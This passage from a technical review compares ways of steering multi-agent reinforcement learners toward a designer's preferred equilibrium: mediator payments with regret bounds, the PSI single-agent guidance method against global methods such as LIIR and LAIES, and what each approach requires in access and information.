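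Payoffs in this game range from 0 to 9, so suppose each company's regret is at most 9√T. Company A can then prioritise speed in at most 3√T rounds. Company B receives no payments, but it loses 3 each time it prioritises speed while A optimises space. Given B's regret limit, and allowing for the rounds in which A deviates, these mismatches happen at most 8√T times. Over 100 million rounds, the companies are therefore at (9,9) at least 99.89% of the time, and the mediator pays at most 640,000, or 0.0064 per round.

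This guarantee is stronger than the earlier ones for belief learners because it holds for any pair of learners within the regret limit. It doesn't extend to three companies if only A is paid, since B and C can keep each other at the bad equilibrium. If the mediator pays both A and B enough that space is the better choice in every case, C follows. The same ordering condition therefore applies to payments as to commitment.

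### What payments can and cannot reach

Payments can disappear over time only because the target is already an equilibrium. Zhang, Farina and colleagues note Monderer and Tennenholtz's related result that only Nash equilibria can be implemented at no cost in the end. To sustain mutual cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the mediator would have to pay each agent more than 1 in every round, forever.

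Games with several moves are harder if the mediator sees only the moves that the agents make and not their full policies. An observer of a Hanabi game is in this position, because nobody sees how a player would have responded to a different hint. No fixed limit on the payment per round is then sufficient in general. Steering is possible if the limit can grow in proportion to T^(1/8), but convergence slows to T^(−1/8). Ignoring constants, 100 million rounds would bring the average payment down to 0.1 instead of 0.01. (The introduction attaches this result to the case where the mediator sees full policies, but its summary table assigns it to the harder case.)

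The mediator can also give the agents advice. In some games, the best equilibrium involves randomising, and payments alone cannot steer the agents to it. Advice lets the mediator reach more outcomes, including some that no agent could arrange alone in a single round. In the concert game, the mediator could toss a coin to choose a concert and recommend it to both agents. Each would earn 1.5 on average, and neither would gain by ignoring the advice.

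In games with simultaneous moves, the mediator can compute the best equilibrium while steering the agents towards it, so it doesn't need a target in advance. This slows the rate from T^(−1/4) to T^(−1/6).

### PSI against global methods

Liu and colleagues compared PSI with guiding all the agents in two ways. One comparison used GPSI, which gives every agent the PSI module. Task scores were similar under PSI and GPSI, but each agent guided by GPSI followed the convention less closely than the targeted agent did under PSI.

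This is the fairer comparison, because both methods include the same knowledge of the convention. It suggests that guiding the second player adds little to the task score. But the figure per guided agent can mislead a designer who wants the whole group to follow the convention. For example, two guided players who each follow it 80% of the time follow it more often in total than a pair in which one follows it 95% of the time and the other 20%.

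In the other comparison, Liu and colleagues tested PSI against LIIR for the policy-based algorithms and LAIES for the value-based ones. They conclude that PSI "consistently outperforms" global guidance in both the landmark task and Hanabi, though in an appendix they say only that it generally did so for two of the Hanabi algorithms. PSI also scored higher in the four-player version of Hanabi. Again, they report only learning curves from five runs.

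Liu and colleagues blame the weaker results of global guidance on the difficulty of giving several agents useful goals that don't conflict. That may be true, but the experiments also differ in what the designer knew.

| | One agent receives the extra reward | Every agent receives one |
|---|---|---|
| The reward contains the designer's goal | PSI | GPSI |
| The reward does not contain it | Not tested | LIIR, LAIES |

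PSI and LIIR differ in both respects, so comparing them can't show which one matters. In Hanabi, PSI started with a convention that human players had already found useful, while LIIR and LAIES had to improve play without it. Since GPSI scored about as well as PSI, the convention is the more likely explanation for most of the gap. Comparing GPSI with LIIR and LAIES using the same base algorithms would test this directly, as would giving LIIR's kind of learned reward to only one agent. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds human expertise into the intrinsic rewards of all the agents, so it would be a better baseline for PSI than methods that use none.

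LAIES was also at a disadvantage because it ran with individual diligence only. Liu and colleagues left out collaborative diligence because it needs the agents' joint actions during training, which they say PSI and the other methods do not use. That reason holds when the base algorithm is independent Q-learning. But VDN, QMIX and PQN-VDN already use every agent's action to calculate their shared error, so the full version of LAIES would not have needed any extra information with those algorithms.

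The tasks may not have suited LAIES either. In the landmark task, the landmarks never move, so it isn't clear what external state an agent could change, and the paper's description of the LAIES set-up doesn't say what it used as external state. In Hanabi, every card a player plays or discards changes the state of the game, whether or not the move is good.

Liu and colleagues draw acyclic relevance graphs for both kinds of guidance, so the graphs don't explain the gap. In their formal model of global guidance, all the agents also share the reward for the secondary goal, which neither LIIR nor LAIES provides. The comparisons with these two methods include only task scores, so they don't show how often the groups reached the designer's preferred equilibrium.

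No experiment compared PSI with payments or with a method that uses human feedback. Liu and colleagues propose PSI because guiding a whole group by hand is difficult, but in their tests a few lines of code provided the guidance. It is still unknown how much human effort PSI would save.

### What each approach requires

| Approach | Access to the agents | Information needed | How the work grows with the group |
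|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment or a bonus for one agent | Control of that agent | Whether the others will follow | Little, if one agent is enough |
| LIIR | Control of every agent's training | The task reward | One reward function per agent |
| Social influence | Control of the influencers' training | How the others respond to each action | With the number of pairs, if everyone is an influencer |
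| Human feedback | Control of every agent's training | Human judgements, including of deviations | More agents to watch and more deviations to compare |
| Payments | A way to observe and pay each agent | The payoffs and what the designer wants | One stream of payments per agent |

Guidance signals can conflict when agents have to do different things. Ten companies that should all optimise space can receive the same bonus without conflict, but in the landmark task, sending all three agents to the first landmark would cause collisions. If each agent received a randomly chosen landmark as its goal, only 6 of the 27 possible assignments would give them all different landmarks. To guide all three, the designer has to coordinate their goals, which means solving much of the agents' problem for them. If the designer guides only one agent, no other agent receives a goal that could conflict with it,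 and the group can work out the rest of the assignment.

The drawback of guiding a single agent is that the guidance depends entirely on it. If that agent breaks down or learns the wrong behaviour during training, the group gets no guidance. Whoever takes control of it also gains its influence over the others. Guiding more agents helps only if the guidance still works when some of them fail. Suppose that, in the group of ten companies, each guided company does what the designer intends with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and that the rest follow once six optimise space.

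| Companies guided | Chance that the whole group can follow |
|---|---|
| 6 | 74% |
| 7 | 96% |
| 8 | 99.4% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% |

Guiding exactly six companies is riskier than relying on one reliable leader where one is enough, because the guidance has to work on all six. Guiding two spare companies as well removes most of the risk. In the weak-link game, by contrast, the designer can leave at most one agent to follow unguided, and so has to guide almost everyone.

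Many designers can't guide every agent. Liu and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars merging onto a highway. The cars have no common communication protocol, and someone would have to check that every instruction was safe. But one car could slow down or yield so that the others could arrange themselves around it. LIIR and human feedback wouldn't help here without access to the other cars' training.

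Unlike most global methods, payments leave the agents' programs unchanged. A city could charge less for a certain lane and let each manufacturer's cars learn to respond. The city would still need a way to see what each car did, and the cars would have to take the price into account.

A designer can also guide a subset of the agents, as in earlier work by Balcan and colleagues (2014) that Zhang, Farina and colleagues discuss. In that work, a central authority advises some of the agents, who follow the advice at first even against their own interest, while the others best-respond. The group then reaches an outcome close to the best one, but the authority must be able to count on that initial obedience. A designer who owns a few of the agents can program them to obey, and can use the ordering condition to check whether the others will follow.
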